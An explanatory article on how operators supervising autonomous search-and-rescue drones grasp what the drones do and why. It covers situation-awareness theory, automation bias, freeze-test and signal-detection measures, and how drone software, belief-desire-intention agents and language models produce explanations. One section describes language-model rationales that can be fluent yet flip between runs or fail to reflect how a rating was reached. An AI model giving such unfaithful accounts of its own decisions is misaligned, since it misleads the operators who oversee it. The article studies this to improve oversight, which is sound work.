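# How operators of small drones understand what an autonomous drone is doing and why

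## The operator's task and what understanding a drone means

A small unmanned aircraft system (sUAS), or drone, is an aircraft with nobody on board, together with the ground equipment that controls it. Under US rules, the aircraft is small if it weighs less than 55 pounds. A drone can be flown manually or follow a preplanned route, and some drones now also have software that chooses actions during the flight. The operator is a person on the ground who supervises one or more drones and can step in. Legally, the operator is usually the remote pilot in command, who remains responsible for the flight even when the software chooses a manoeuvre.

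Partway through a search of a river valley for a missing person, a drone drops below its planned height and slows down. The operator sees a short message that the drone has detected mist and is flying lower and slower to see better. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) used this case in designing a display for search missions, in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. The message is an explanation because it gives the event the drone's software registered (mist), the drone's response (flying lower and slower) and the reason for that response (visibility). An operator who reads it knows what the software registered, but not whether there is actually mist in the valley. Much of the research on drone supervision concerns this gap.

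### From waypoints to onboard decisions

DroneResponse, the research system behind that display, gives each drone a camera, a satellite positioning receiver (GPS) and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Onboard computer-vision models, which are programs trained on example pictures, label what the camera images show, such as mist or a person, and give each label a confidence value. Other software, called a state-transition model, stores the drone's current state, such as searching or tracking, and the conditions under which it may move to a different one. For such a drone, "deciding" means that a label has met a condition. When the vision model finds a person with enough confidence, the drone switches from searching to tracking and follows the person. When a weather model classes the scene as mist, rain or snow, the drone flies lower and more slowly so that the person detector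 still gets usable images.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied two other behaviours. The autopilot returns the drone to its launch point when the battery falls below a threshold or the signal drops out. A route planner steers around no-fly zones such as hospitals and stadiums, and requests human help if it can't find a route. In 2021 this last feature existed only as an on-screen mock-up.

In 2020, emergency responders tended to fly drones by hand or to use off-the-shelf applications for programming waypoints, the points on a map that a drone visits in order, according to *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020). Waypoints make supervision fairly easy because the operator chose the route, so a drone that leaves it either has a fault or has been blown off course. The operator can't assume this when the drone makes its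 own decisions. If it sinks ten metres in the middle of a search, the operator can't tell by watching from the ground whether it is failing or doing what its designers intended.

The older modes are still in use. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality interface for building inspection in which a drone can inspect a façade by itself or follow waypoints that the operator has just moved, or the operator can fly it with a pair of control sticks while watching its camera view. Each switch between these modes can cause *mode error*, in which the operator thinks the drone is in one mode when it is in another, and so it behaves unexpectedly.

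### In the loop and on the loop

An operator *in the loop* approves an action before the drone carries it out. An operator *on the loop* watches while the drone decides and acts by itself, and may intervene. Operators on the loop have to find out what the drone is doing and why, whereas those in the loop know this with almost no extra effort because they made or at least approved the plan.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river rescue scenario, developed with emergency responders, in which a drone's vision model detects a possible victim with confidence above a set threshold. If the drone has a high level of autonomy, it starts tracking at once and raises an alert, and the human commander checks the images and confirms the sighting while the drone is already tracking. If its level is low, it needs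 human approval before it starts. The aircraft, camera and detection are the same in both cases; only the drone's permission differs, and the operator can change that in flight. "In the loop" and "on the loop" therefore describe single decisions better than whole aircraft, since the same drone may be allowed to descend in mist without approval but need it before following a person.

If an operator in the loop answers late, the drone has to wait, but if an operator on the loop objects late, a wrong action continues until then.

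Agrawal and colleagues describe operators who intervene by supplying a fact the drone lacks, such as a new arrival time for the rescue boat, by confirming or refuting a sighting, by giving a direct command, or by raising or lowering the drone's permissions. An operator might, for instance, withdraw permission to track in weather that the vision model wasn't trained for. To do that, the operator needs to know when the drone's detections become unreliable, as well as what it is doing at the moment.

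Watching is a poor way to stay informed. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a study of supervision across several kinds of autonomous vehicle, starts from the well-known problem that people's awareness and performance tend to slip when automation takes them away from active control and continuous monitoring. Human-factors researchers call this being *out of the loop*. On-the-loop operators slide into this state when nothing has happened for a while.

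### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, gave the standard account of what such an operator loses. Her 1995 theory divides *situation awareness*, or "knowing what is going on", into three levels. Perception is noticing the elements around one that matter, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is predicting their state in the near future. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes these levels for pilots and controllers. The idea began in aviation and spread to other fields; *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* counted 6,940 articles on it by March 2024.

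For three things that a search drone may do by itself, the levels come out like this:

| | Flying lower in mist | Tracking a person | Re-planning a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The drone has lost height and speed; its video looks hazy | The drone has left its search pattern and is following something | The drone's line on the map has changed |
| Comprehension | The software classed the haze as mist and is protecting its ability to detect people; the haze is mist, or is not | The software labelled a shape as a person; the shape is a person, or is not; nobody is searching the rest of that drone's area | The old line crossed a no-fly zone, and the new one goes around it |
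| Projection | The search will take longer than planned | Where the person is heading, and whether the battery will last until rescuers arrive | When the drone will arrive, and whether its new path crosses another drone's |

Projection is easy to underrate. A camera pointing straight down films a strip of ground whose width is proportional to the drone's height. If the drone halves both its height and its speed, it covers a quarter as much ground per minute, so an area that needed another ten minutes now needs forty. An operator can read the mist message, confirm the mist on the video, approve of the descent, and still fail to see that the battery will run out before the search is done.

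An operator has to comprehend both the environment and the drone's reasons for acting, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. Endsley's definition concerns the meaning of things in the environment. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, as understanding the reasoning behind the current state of the environment, which includes the drone's own reasons when it has just changed course. Knowing the drone's reason also tells the operator what happened in the environment, provided the drone detected it correctly. If it did not, the operator can understand exactly why the drone descended and still be wrong about the environment.

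### Four questions, and how each answer goes wrong

The operator has to judge whether an event occurred, whether the drone's action suits it, whether the drone is carrying out that action, and what comes next. The operator can get each of these wrong separately.

A drone can make two kinds of detection error. It can detect something that isn't there, as in one scenario that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recorded, where a drone took a ball for a person and began to follow it. The display in their study always presented the event as the software had registered it, so it explained a false detection as clearly as a true one, reporting that the drone had detected a person and was now tracking them. The drone can also miss an event. If mist comes in and the weather model does not register it, the drone carries on at full height even though its person detector has become less reliable. The operator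 then has no explanation to read or doubt, so better wording cannot help, and they have to notice the haze in the video unprompted.

The second question arises even when the detection is right. Flying lower in mist is sensible over open water but less so among trees and power lines. A drone with a low battery should normally go home, but Agrawal and colleagues describe an exception drawn from discussions with the US Navy. If a drone has found someone overboard and no other drone or rescue unit is near, it should stay until its power fails, land on the water and serve as a beacon. Their system would switch off the automatic return by itself in that situation, though they add that a human might have good reasons to switch it on again. A rule that suits most missions can be wrong for a particular one, and the people on the ground often know the facts that make it wrong.

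Failures can also occur at a third point, execution. A message that the drone is returning to its launch point shows only the command, which the drone may fail to carry out. One of the recorded scenarios in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study includes a return command that fails, after which the drone requests manual control to prevent a crash. Without such a request, the operator must detect the failure by comparing the drone's height reading and map position with what it was supposed to do.

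The last question depends on the others, so an early mistake can affect later answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe how pilots lose situation awareness. The pilot misses a critical event, and their mental picture starts to differ from reality. They interpret later events to fit that picture until something happens that doesn't fit. They then have to rebuild the picture quickly, if there is time. In the search, an operator who has mistakenly accepted that the drone is tracking the missing person will read its turns as the person's wandering, may call the other drones home, and may find out about the ball only when the rescue boat arrives.

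### Automation bias and four design problems

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without adequately checking the available evidence. An operator who relies on the drone's report about mist without looking at the video on the screen shows this bias. An operator whose video link has failed, and who has no other way to check for mist, does not, because there is no available evidence to check.

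The bias is one result of misplaced trust, meaning trust that does not match how well the system performs in the current conditions. Operators can trust a system too much or too little. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) uses the established terms *misuse* for accepting wrong advice and *disuse* for rejecting right advice. It describes trust as calibrated when a person can predict the automation's errors from an understanding of how it performs under various conditions. The paper notes that reliance also depends on the risk attached to a decision and the person's ability to do the job by hand.

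A display can improve or worsen an operator's situation awareness. Endsley listed eight common design problems that damage it and called them "demons". Agrawal and Cleland-Huang single out four as particularly relevant to supervising several drones.

*Information overload* means the operator cannot process everything on the screen in the time available. Four drones, each with its own video, battery level and position, are already a lot to follow, even before two of them display explanations within the same few seconds.

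An operator with an *errant mental model* has a wrong idea of the situation or of how the system works, and so misinterprets correct information. For example, an operator who believes that these drones descend only to land will mistake the mist manoeuvre for the end of the flight. JPT's *complexity decreases situation awareness increases human error*, a petroleum-industry magazine's account of a talk by Endsley, attributes poor models to lack of experience and the arrival of automation. It adds that people without a sound model cannot project outcomes well.

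*Misplaced salience* occurs when colours, alarms and warnings draw the eye to the wrong place or hide how pieces of information belong together. For example, a flashing mist alert may draw attention away from a small grey note that another drone has lost its signal. In *attentional tunnelling*, the operator fixes on one item, such as the video of a possible victim, and misses the rest of the screen.

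Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Two extra sentences about why the drone descended may correct a wrong mental model but add to the overload. A bright border around an explanation may get the operator to read it but also hold their attention there too long. The amount of information a display gives about an automated system's goals, reasoning and predictions, which researchers call its *transparency*, is therefore a poor guide by itself to how much the operator will understand.

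### Measuring what the operator knows

In a *freeze test*, the researcher stops a simulation, hides the display and asks the participant what is going on, then compares the answers with what was actually happening. The best-known version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; this is Tristan Endsley, not Mica) gives clear sample questions from a flight-simulator task with fuel tanks and pumps. Asking whether a given pump is on tests perception. Asking whether the fuel in a given tank is rising or falling tests comprehension, because the answer requires knowing about every pump connected to the tank and how their flows add up. Asking whether the tank will fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds tests projection. Participants answered 18 such questions after each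 of twelve stretches of flight, which varied in length so that nobody could predict the stop. All the questions were yes-or-no, so a person who knew nothing would still have got about half of them right, and guessing can therefore make a freeze score look better than it is.

Xu and colleagues asked drone pilots questions whose answers were harder to guess: how many drones have stopped their automatic inspection, what stopped each one, and how many more are likely to stop within the next minute. For the search in the valley, the equivalent questions would be how high the drone is, why it descended, and how likely it is to finish on its current battery. A careful experimenter would also ask whether there was any mist.

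SAGAT holds up fairly well. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a January 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, reports a meta-analysis of 152 studies in which SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis by level or question. Nguyen and colleagues object that questions in front of a blank screen may test memory instead of awareness. A meta-analysis described in the 2026 review weakens that objection, since it found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. Earlier reviews disagree about whether the freezes disturb the task. SAGAT is mostly limited to simulators and recordings, because nobody can stop a real search to blank the screen and ask questions.

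Asking people how aware they felt is much easier. The most common questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which participants fill in after the task. They rate the demand on their attention (D), their supply of attention (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), and the score is S + U − D. One difficulty is that two operators with the same knowledge of the drone can get different scores if one of them felt the task demanded more attention.

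When people rate their own awareness, they cannot take into account what they failed to notice. An operator who never saw the haze does not know they missed it, and will honestly report a good grasp of the situation. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the answers to direct questions, but most found no significant correlation. The review cites one explanation, that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. It also notes that participants whose task went well tend to rate their awareness highly even when it was low. One study asked participants both to answer questions and to state how sure they were. Their SART scores rose with their confidence but fell as their accuracy rose.

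A negative correlation in a single study is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be wary of any finding that operators "felt better informed" by an explanation. The operator who believes a false mist report thinks they know what happened, what the drone did and why. They may feel better informed than an operator who looked at the video and is unsure what it shows.

Separate scales measure workload. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), participants rate mental, physical and time demand, performance, effort and frustration. The full version weights the six ratings by their importance to the person, while the "raw" version omits the weights. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang used the raw version and dropped physical demand because their participants only watched. The Bedford scale comes from flight testing. The pilot works through a decision tree about how much spare mental capacity was left and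 arrives at a single rating from 1 to 10, where a higher number means a heavier workload.

Awareness often falls as workload rises. In a task with unmanned inspection vehicles, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that it fell by about 20% (*Divergence in situation awareness and workload*). But a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other, because a bored operator has a low workload and may not know that the drone has descended. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* pairs SART with the NASA-TLX, but both are self-ratings, so neither checks what the operator knew.

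### Measuring what the operator accepts

Operators need awareness so that they can decide whether to accept or overrule a drone's report. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* distinguishes discriminability, how well a person can tell two states of the world apart, from response bias, how readily the person gives one answer over the other. A good measure of the operator's decisions has to separate the two, which a simple percentage of correct decisions does not do.

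Automated advice is either right or wrong, and the person who receives it can accept or reject it. The *hit rate* H is the share of right advice that the person accepts. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The *false alarm rate* F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. Neither the hit rate nor the correct rejection rate means much alone, because an operator who accepts all advice has a perfect hit rate but catches no errors.

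Two formulas combine the rates. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is the usual reference for calculating them. Researchers apply both to all kinds of judgement, including judgements of faint stimuli in the brain-activity study *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

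The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is zero at 0.5, positive above that and negative below. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and a larger d′ means that they discriminate better between the two. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting advice, a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it, and a c of zero means that they lean neither way. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers move proportions of exactly 0 or 1 slightly towards 0.5 before calculating.

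Tatasciore and colleagues supply numbers for an example. Their participants, 131 students, chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a recommendation from a program that was right 75% of the time. With the fuller of two displays of the program's reasoning, they accepted 91% of the right recommendations and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. So H = 0.91 and F = 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. The normal curve gives z(0.91) ≈ 1.34 and z(0.27) ≈ −0.61. Then d′ ≈ 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95, and c ≈ −½(1.34 − 0.61), or about −0.36. (The average d′ in the study itself is a little higher, between 2.13 and 2.18, because the researchers calculated it for each participant first and averaged afterwards.)

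With a c of −0.36, a person accepts 91% of right advice and rejects 73% of wrong advice. Both figures would be about 84% for a person with the same d′ and no leaning toward accepting advice.

Leaning towards acceptance need not be a fault. When 75 of every 100 recommendations are right, a person who leans this way makes about 86 or 87 correct choices, compared with about 84 for a neutral person. An even stronger leaning, with c near −0.56, would give the most correct choices at this d′, and would be best if both kinds of error were equally serious. In a search they seldom are. Accepting a false sighting ties up a drone and perhaps a boat, while rejecting a true one may lead to a death. That is a reason to lean towards acceptance when a drone reports a person, but not when it reports mist. The researchers chose the 25% error rate partly to get enough wrong recommendations to analyse. An operator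 whose drone errs once in a hundred reports gets far less practice at catching errors, so the laboratory rejection rates may not apply.

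## How a drone's software produces an explanation

The mist message from the river valley is the last output of a chain of programs, most of which exist to fly the drone. Software labels a camera image, the label triggers a change of height or task, and software on the ground turns a record of that change into a sentence. Information is lost along the way, and an early error still reaches the operator as a well-formed sentence.

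### From camera image to message

*Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) traces a fog warning through DroneResponse. The drone's weather model classifies the scene as foggy and publishes an alert on an onboard message service. The program that runs the mission subscribes to these alerts, so it reduces the drone's height and speed, then publishes a message giving the change and the reason for it. A radio link carries this message to the ground control station, the computer that coordinates the drones. Nothing appears on the operator's screen until another program there determines whether to raise an alert and what kind. In this example, the operator knows that a storm is approaching and orders the drone back to its original speed, but leaves it at the lower height.

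The software runs more checks when it detects a possible person. The vision model gives each detection two scores. *Confidence* is the estimated probability that the label is right. *Reliability* drops when the image is noisy or the scene is unlike the model's training images. The software ignores any detection below a set confidence. In a middle band of confidence, the drone takes no action if reliability is high and prompts the operator to check if it is low. This is because a weak detection in a clear, familiar scene is probably a rock, but one in fog may be a person the model can't identify. Designers can lower the thresholds for a task such as finding someone in the water, but the drone will then prompt the operator more often.

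At the start of a mission, the drone sets up its state machine from a mission file that lists the tasks and the permitted moves between them. A sighting can switch the drone from searching to tracking only if the file includes that move. In mist, the drone changes its height and speed settings but keeps searching, so a display that showed only its current task would not show the change.

### The mist event as a record

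The step from data to sentence is simple. As Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe it, a drone that changes its behaviour collects one snippet of text for the event, one for its response and one for the reason, and a program on the ground fits them into a template. For the mist in the valley, a full record might look like this:

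| Part of the record | Mist example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Misty weather conditions; score 0.87, threshold 0.80 | Weather model |
| State | Searching, before and after | State machine |
| Action | Height from 30 m to 22 m; speed from 6 m/s to 4 m/s | New settings for the current task |
| Reason | Limited visibility | Snippet that goes with the rule |
| Sentence on the screen | The blue drone identified misty weather and reduced its altitude by 8 m because of limited visibility | Template |

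The snippets about mist, the 8-metre descent and visibility are the paper's own, and the other figures are illustrative.

The software computed the event and the action in this record during the flight, but the reason is the designers' purpose in writing the rule. The drone did not work out for itself that mist would hide a person from its camera. The sentence also omits the change of speed and the score, which was only just above the threshold. The record does not include how much longer the search will now take or what else the drone could have done.

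### Faithful explanations of false events

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that led to the action, even if the event it reports did not happen. A sentence built from logged data is usually faithful, because it uses the label that triggered the manoeuvre. The message about the ball that a drone mistook for a person, for example, was faithful even though the label was wrong.

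An explanation can match what the operator sees and still give the wrong reason for the drone's behavior. Suppose a drone descends because it has come too close to its maximum permitted altitude. A separate program, which receives only the hazy video and the change in height, reports that the drone is flying lower because of mist. There is mist, so an operator who checks the video will find nothing wrong with the explanation. They will then wrongly expect the drone to climb when the air clears.

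Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, that *post hoc* methods, which produce an explanation after the decision, need not follow the reasoning that led to it. These methods are convenient because they work with many kinds of software, including neural networks whose internal workings nobody can read directly. An operator can look at the video to check whether a reported event happened, but not whether the explanation gives the drone's actual reasons. Checking the reasons requires comparing the explanation with the software's records, which few operators could do during a search.

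### Reading off beliefs and goals

One way to get faithful explanations is to design the decision-making software so that its reasons are easy to read. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, for example, is a program that stores three kinds of data: *beliefs* (statements about the world), *desires* (goals), and *intentions* (the goals it is currently acting on). These technical terms do not imply that the program has a mind.

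*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent designed for a drone that fetches an object. Each of the agent's plans consists of a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a series of steps. The agent selects the plan for returning to base if it believes a sensor has malfunctioned, and the plan for landing where it is if it believes the engine has malfunctioned. The belief about the sensor explains a return to base faithfully because the program tested that belief when it chose the plan. Sado and colleagues describe agents that log their past beliefs and goals and pick the relevant ones when somebody asks for an explanation. The same action can be explained by a belief or a goal. For example, a search drone descended because it had registered mist, or because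 it had the goal of keeping people detectable.

Archibald and colleagues started from an agent language that deleted an intention once it could go no further, without recording whether it had succeeded or failed. They added a status to each task (pending, active, success or failure) and an estimate of progress. An agent that has reached the third of four steps in its current plan is 75% done. If that step fails and the agent falls back on a five-step plan and has reached its second step, the estimate drops to 40%. The estimate is based on the number of steps rather than the time they take, so taking off counts as much as searching a whole valley. The designers can also mark beliefs that should draw the operator's attention. For example, once the drone has parked itself after an engine fault, it sends its coordinates to a human teammate.

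Archibald and colleagues verified the design by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The required properties held in all 44 states, including that a completed intention always leads to a task marked as successful. This is good evidence that the status labels match what the program does. No operators took part, so the study does not show whether people understand the labels.

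The explanation goes no further back than the drone's beliefs. In a search drone, the belief that a person is in view would come from a neural network, and the stored statement doesn't include how the network arrived at it. Beliefs also don't explain every choice. The fetching drone has three plans for reaching its destination by different routes, and all three require that neither the sensor nor the engine has failed. Its log can therefore show why it set off but not why it took one route instead of another.

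Some agents also try to explain unexpected events. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, which compares the state it predicted with the state it observes and, if they differ, infers a hidden cause. If a search drone built this way suddenly lost height, it might infer a downdraught. That could help an operator notice that the drone isn't carrying out its plan, but the display would have to mark the inferred cause as a hypothesis.

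### Why this route and not another

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 experts on robot swarms about a hurricane rescue in which a group of drones suddenly stops on the way to its destination, or misses casualties. One expert asked why the swarm had followed this route and not another, a question that belief logs leave open. The experts also wanted to know how many drones had detected a casualty and how far the drones' findings agreed, which a message about a single drone can't tell them. They couldn't tell from the behaviour alone why the swarm had stopped. One suggested that the drones were charging their batteries as planned, and another that they were avoiding obstacles.

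A route planner can be used to explain why the drone didn't take a particular route, because it compares routes on a measure such as distance or time and rejects those that break a rule. The operator names the route they expected, and the planner checks how it compares and whether it breaks a rule. For the drone in the valley, the explanation might be that the direct line is 500 metres shorter but crosses a hospital's no-fly zone. This is more informative than a message that the drone has changed course, because it also shows the operator what would have to change for the direct line to be acceptable.

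When an operator expected a different route, the reason is often that their map lacks something on the planner's map. The explanation can then consist of the missing facts, which researchers call *model reconciliation*. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) tested this with participants who received explanations as changes to their own map. It also considered having the robot follow a plan that already looks sensible on the person's map. Such a plan needs less explanation but is less efficient. A drone might, for instance, take a longer route that its operator finds obvious. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), participants understood explanations given as changes to a map or model and considered them necessary. Some participants who had to write explanations themselves compared how efficient the plan and its alternatives were, much as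 a planner would.

The people in these studies were not supervising drones in flight, where there is less time to compare maps. The method also requires the software to have a fairly accurate estimate of what the operator's map contains. An explanation can justify a route only according to the planner's own map. If a no-fly zone lapsed last week and nobody updated the file, the explanation will give the planner's exact reason for a detour that is no longer needed.

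### Pictures as evidence

An operator who doubts a detection needs evidence that doesn't depend on the software's labels and rules, and the most direct source is the image. After a first trial of their display, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang added the relevant video frames to the explanation box so that users could check an event without searching the screen for the right video. If the software has labelled a ball as a person, a frame with the object outlined lets the operator see the mistake. Logged states, beliefs and route costs can't reveal it, because the software produces them all on the assumption that the label is correct.

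A frame doesn't show why the model assigned its label, though. Researchers have tried to show this with visual explanations, which typically highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared genuine visual explanations of an image model's predictions with spurious and random ones, and none of them had a clear effect on how accurately people judged the images. The experiment didn't involve drones, but it suggests that highlighting a region may not help an operator catch errors. In thick mist, the plain frame may also be as unclear to the operator as it was to the model, and when the model misses a person, there is no frame to display.

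### Explanations written by language models

Templates and rules cover only the events that designers foresaw. A search drone may find a doll, a bicycle or a hat in a lake, and nobody can list in advance what each would mean for every missing person. Researchers have therefore turned to large language models, which can interpret such objects and write out a reason.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), from the Notre Dame group behind DroneResponse, gives the fullest description of how a search drone's software produces an explanation. In one example, seven drones look for a girl who went missing near a lake, and one detects a red hat in the water. A language model receives descriptions of the hat and the girl, together with search-and-rescue guidance from a database. It rates the hat's relevance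 as high, medium or low and writes a rationale, in this case that the hat matches the girl's clothing. Further prompts cover what the find implies, which search strategy to follow, what safety, legal or ethical concerns arise and whether a human needs to decide.

The ratings have numerical effects. The software converts "high" to 0.8, "medium" to 0.4 and "low" to 0.1, and combines the ratings into a strength γ for the clue:

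γ = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 × confidence in the object's label + 0.25 × confidence in what the find implies

With three high ratings, γ is 0.8. The software multiplies the probability of the favoured strategy by 1 + γ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose searching the region around the girl's last known position starts at 65% and searching the waterways at 12%, as in one of the paper's illustrations. The hat raises the waterways search to about 20% and lowers the region search to about 59%. If the model had generated the word "low" instead of "high" for the hat's relevance, with the other ratings unchanged, γ would have been 0.45 and the probabilities would have shifted less.

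A language model's explanation can change when it is asked the same question again. In another example, a drone searching for a cyclist on a red bicycle found a damaged blue one. The model was asked twice whether the bicycle was relevant. It answered once that it was, because the damage suggested an accident despite the differences, and once that it was not, because the colour and type were wrong. Both answers were fluent, and an operator who saw only one would have had no sign that the other was just as likely.

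A rationale of this kind can be partly faithful. The software passes the rationale about the hat on to the next prompt, so that text influences the plan that follows. But the model produces the rating "high" and its rationale in the same answer, and nothing in the design establishes that the stated reason produced the rating. The match with the girl's clothing may have determined the rating, or the model may have rated the hat highly because it was in water and then written a reason that sounded right. In contrast, when a BDI agent returns to base, anyone can check which belief its program tested.

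The guardrails in the paper's title limit the damage a bad rationale can do. When one strategy clearly dominates, a drone may act within it freely but needs human approval to switch to another. When several strategies are about equally probable, it may switch among them as long as it notifies the operator. A cost-benefit check lets a drone make a minor detour without asking and queues major ones for review. A fixed safety envelope, with limits such as a minimum altitude and a battery reserve, overrides any plan regardless of its rationale. In the lake example, the hat was not enough to override the region search, so the software asked for confirmation. The operator confirmed, and a drone found the girl on the shore. These checks all govern actions, and none of them compares a rationale with the computation behind the rating.

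Cleland-Huang and colleagues ran the system in simulation, with seven missing-person profiles, 20 clues and three locations, but did not measure what operators understood. They used GPT-4o, a model several generations old by late 2026. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages took between two and a half and four minutes. Newer models should make fewer mistakes about bicycles and may well answer faster. But their explanations are still generated text, and a more capable model can write a more convincing reason whether or not it reflects how the decision was made.

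Tests of other recent systems have similar gaps. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) used three simulated drones and measured how much ground they covered and how many survivors they found. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction in ordinary language into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, partly by generating program code. An engineer can read this code to learn what the drones will do, but not why the model wrote it that way. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), sixty participants with professional backgrounds in drones or robots watched clips of missions and chose the system they preferred, which doesn't show whether they understood why a drone had acted. Those who compared the language-model interface with a conventional ground station preferred the language-model interface in three categories of task, although delays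 in long, complex tasks made it less appealing.

### Keeping the operator's view current

Operators also need an explanation while it still applies. Engineers often organise self-adapting software as a *MAPE-K loop*. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether it needs to change, plans the change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. The standard loop has no particular place for a person, but the 2022 paper by Cleland-Huang and colleagues adds one at every stage. The software collects data about the operator as well as the drone, displays its analysis, accepts the operator's plans alongside its own and prompts the operator for help when its confidence is low.

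The additions depend on *runtime models*, descriptions of the current situation that the software updates throughout the flight. One tracks every drone's task and shows each drone as a coloured token on a diagram of possible tasks, so the operator can see, for example, that two are searching and one has found somebody. Another activates only the buttons that currently make sense, removing the video button, for instance, when a drone is flying home with its camera off. A third holds the rules for alerts. The software always displays essential alerts but adds others only up to a maximum number, so it may produce an explanation that the operator never sees.

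The operator's data may still be out of date. In the 2024 version of DroneResponse, the radio link delivers the operator's commands exactly once but doesn't guarantee delivery of the drones' status messages. Cleland-Huang and colleagues acknowledge that operators often act on stale information because of delays in the link and the time people take to think. Their own crash shows how fast the situation can change. A pilot flying a winged drone by hand received a low-battery alert and switched to hovering flight to land at once. The autopilot responded to the low battery by starting an automatic return, which made the drone climb. The pilot overrode it but then had to land from much higher up, and the motors failed. Even an accurate explanation of the climb would have come too late, because the pilot needed to know beforehand what the autopilot would do when the battery ran low.

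The 2024 paper also proposes a runtime model of the operator's workload:

W = 4N + Σ [0.7ᵗ (L + 2M + 3H) + R]

N is the largest number of drones in the air during a recent period, and the sum runs over the time steps t in that period, counting back from the present. L, M and H are the numbers of low-, medium- and high-priority alerts at each step, and R is the time the operator took to answer them. A high-priority alert adds 3 points when it appears and about 1 point three steps later. In the paper's example the score is about 34. Above a threshold such as 60, a drone could make decisions itself and only notify the operator. The drone would no longer have to wait for the operator, but an overloaded operator would have more decisions to understand afterward. The researchers have not yet validated the model in studies with people.

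### When to explain

Many earlier systems gave explanations only on request. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang chose to *push* them, or show them unprompted, because drones act quickly and operators have little time to ask questions. Pushed explanations also reach operators who haven't noticed a change and so wouldn't know to ask. Explanations on request suit deeper questions, such as those supported by a Carnegie Mellon University tool for defending computer systems. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* describes how the tool lets operators ask "why", "why not" and "what if" about possible courses of action. The Notre Dame guardrail system uses both approaches, alerting operators to uncertain decisions and letting them look up the rationale for any decision at any time.

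Language models make it easy to turn requests for explanations into a conversation, but whether that helps operators is an open question. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The experiment was motivated by the concern that conversation might lead operators to rely on a system inappropriately instead of helping them think. Earlier studies had mostly tested fixed explanations in low-risk settings.

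Every explanation a drone sends unasked takes some of the operator's time and may persuade them to overrule a drone that was right. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) treat explaining as an action with a content, an effect and a cost, which the system should take only if it improves the expected outcome. They test this with probabilistic model checking. A program takes a model of the system and the operator that gives each possible step a probability, then calculates how good the results will be on average with and without an explanation.

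A simplified calculation for the mist descent, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose one descent in ten is a mistake and wastes ten minutes of searching. An explanation raises the operator's chance of catching the mistake from 20% to 60%, so it saves 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4 minutes on average. Reading it takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes. If the descent was right, the explanation has a 5% chance of leading the operator to reverse it, which wastes four minutes. This adds an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 minutes. The total time lost is 0.28 minutes, less than the 0.4 minutes saved, so the drone should explain. If only one descent in fifty were a mistake, the explanation would save 0.08 minutes and lose about 0.3, so the drone should not explain.

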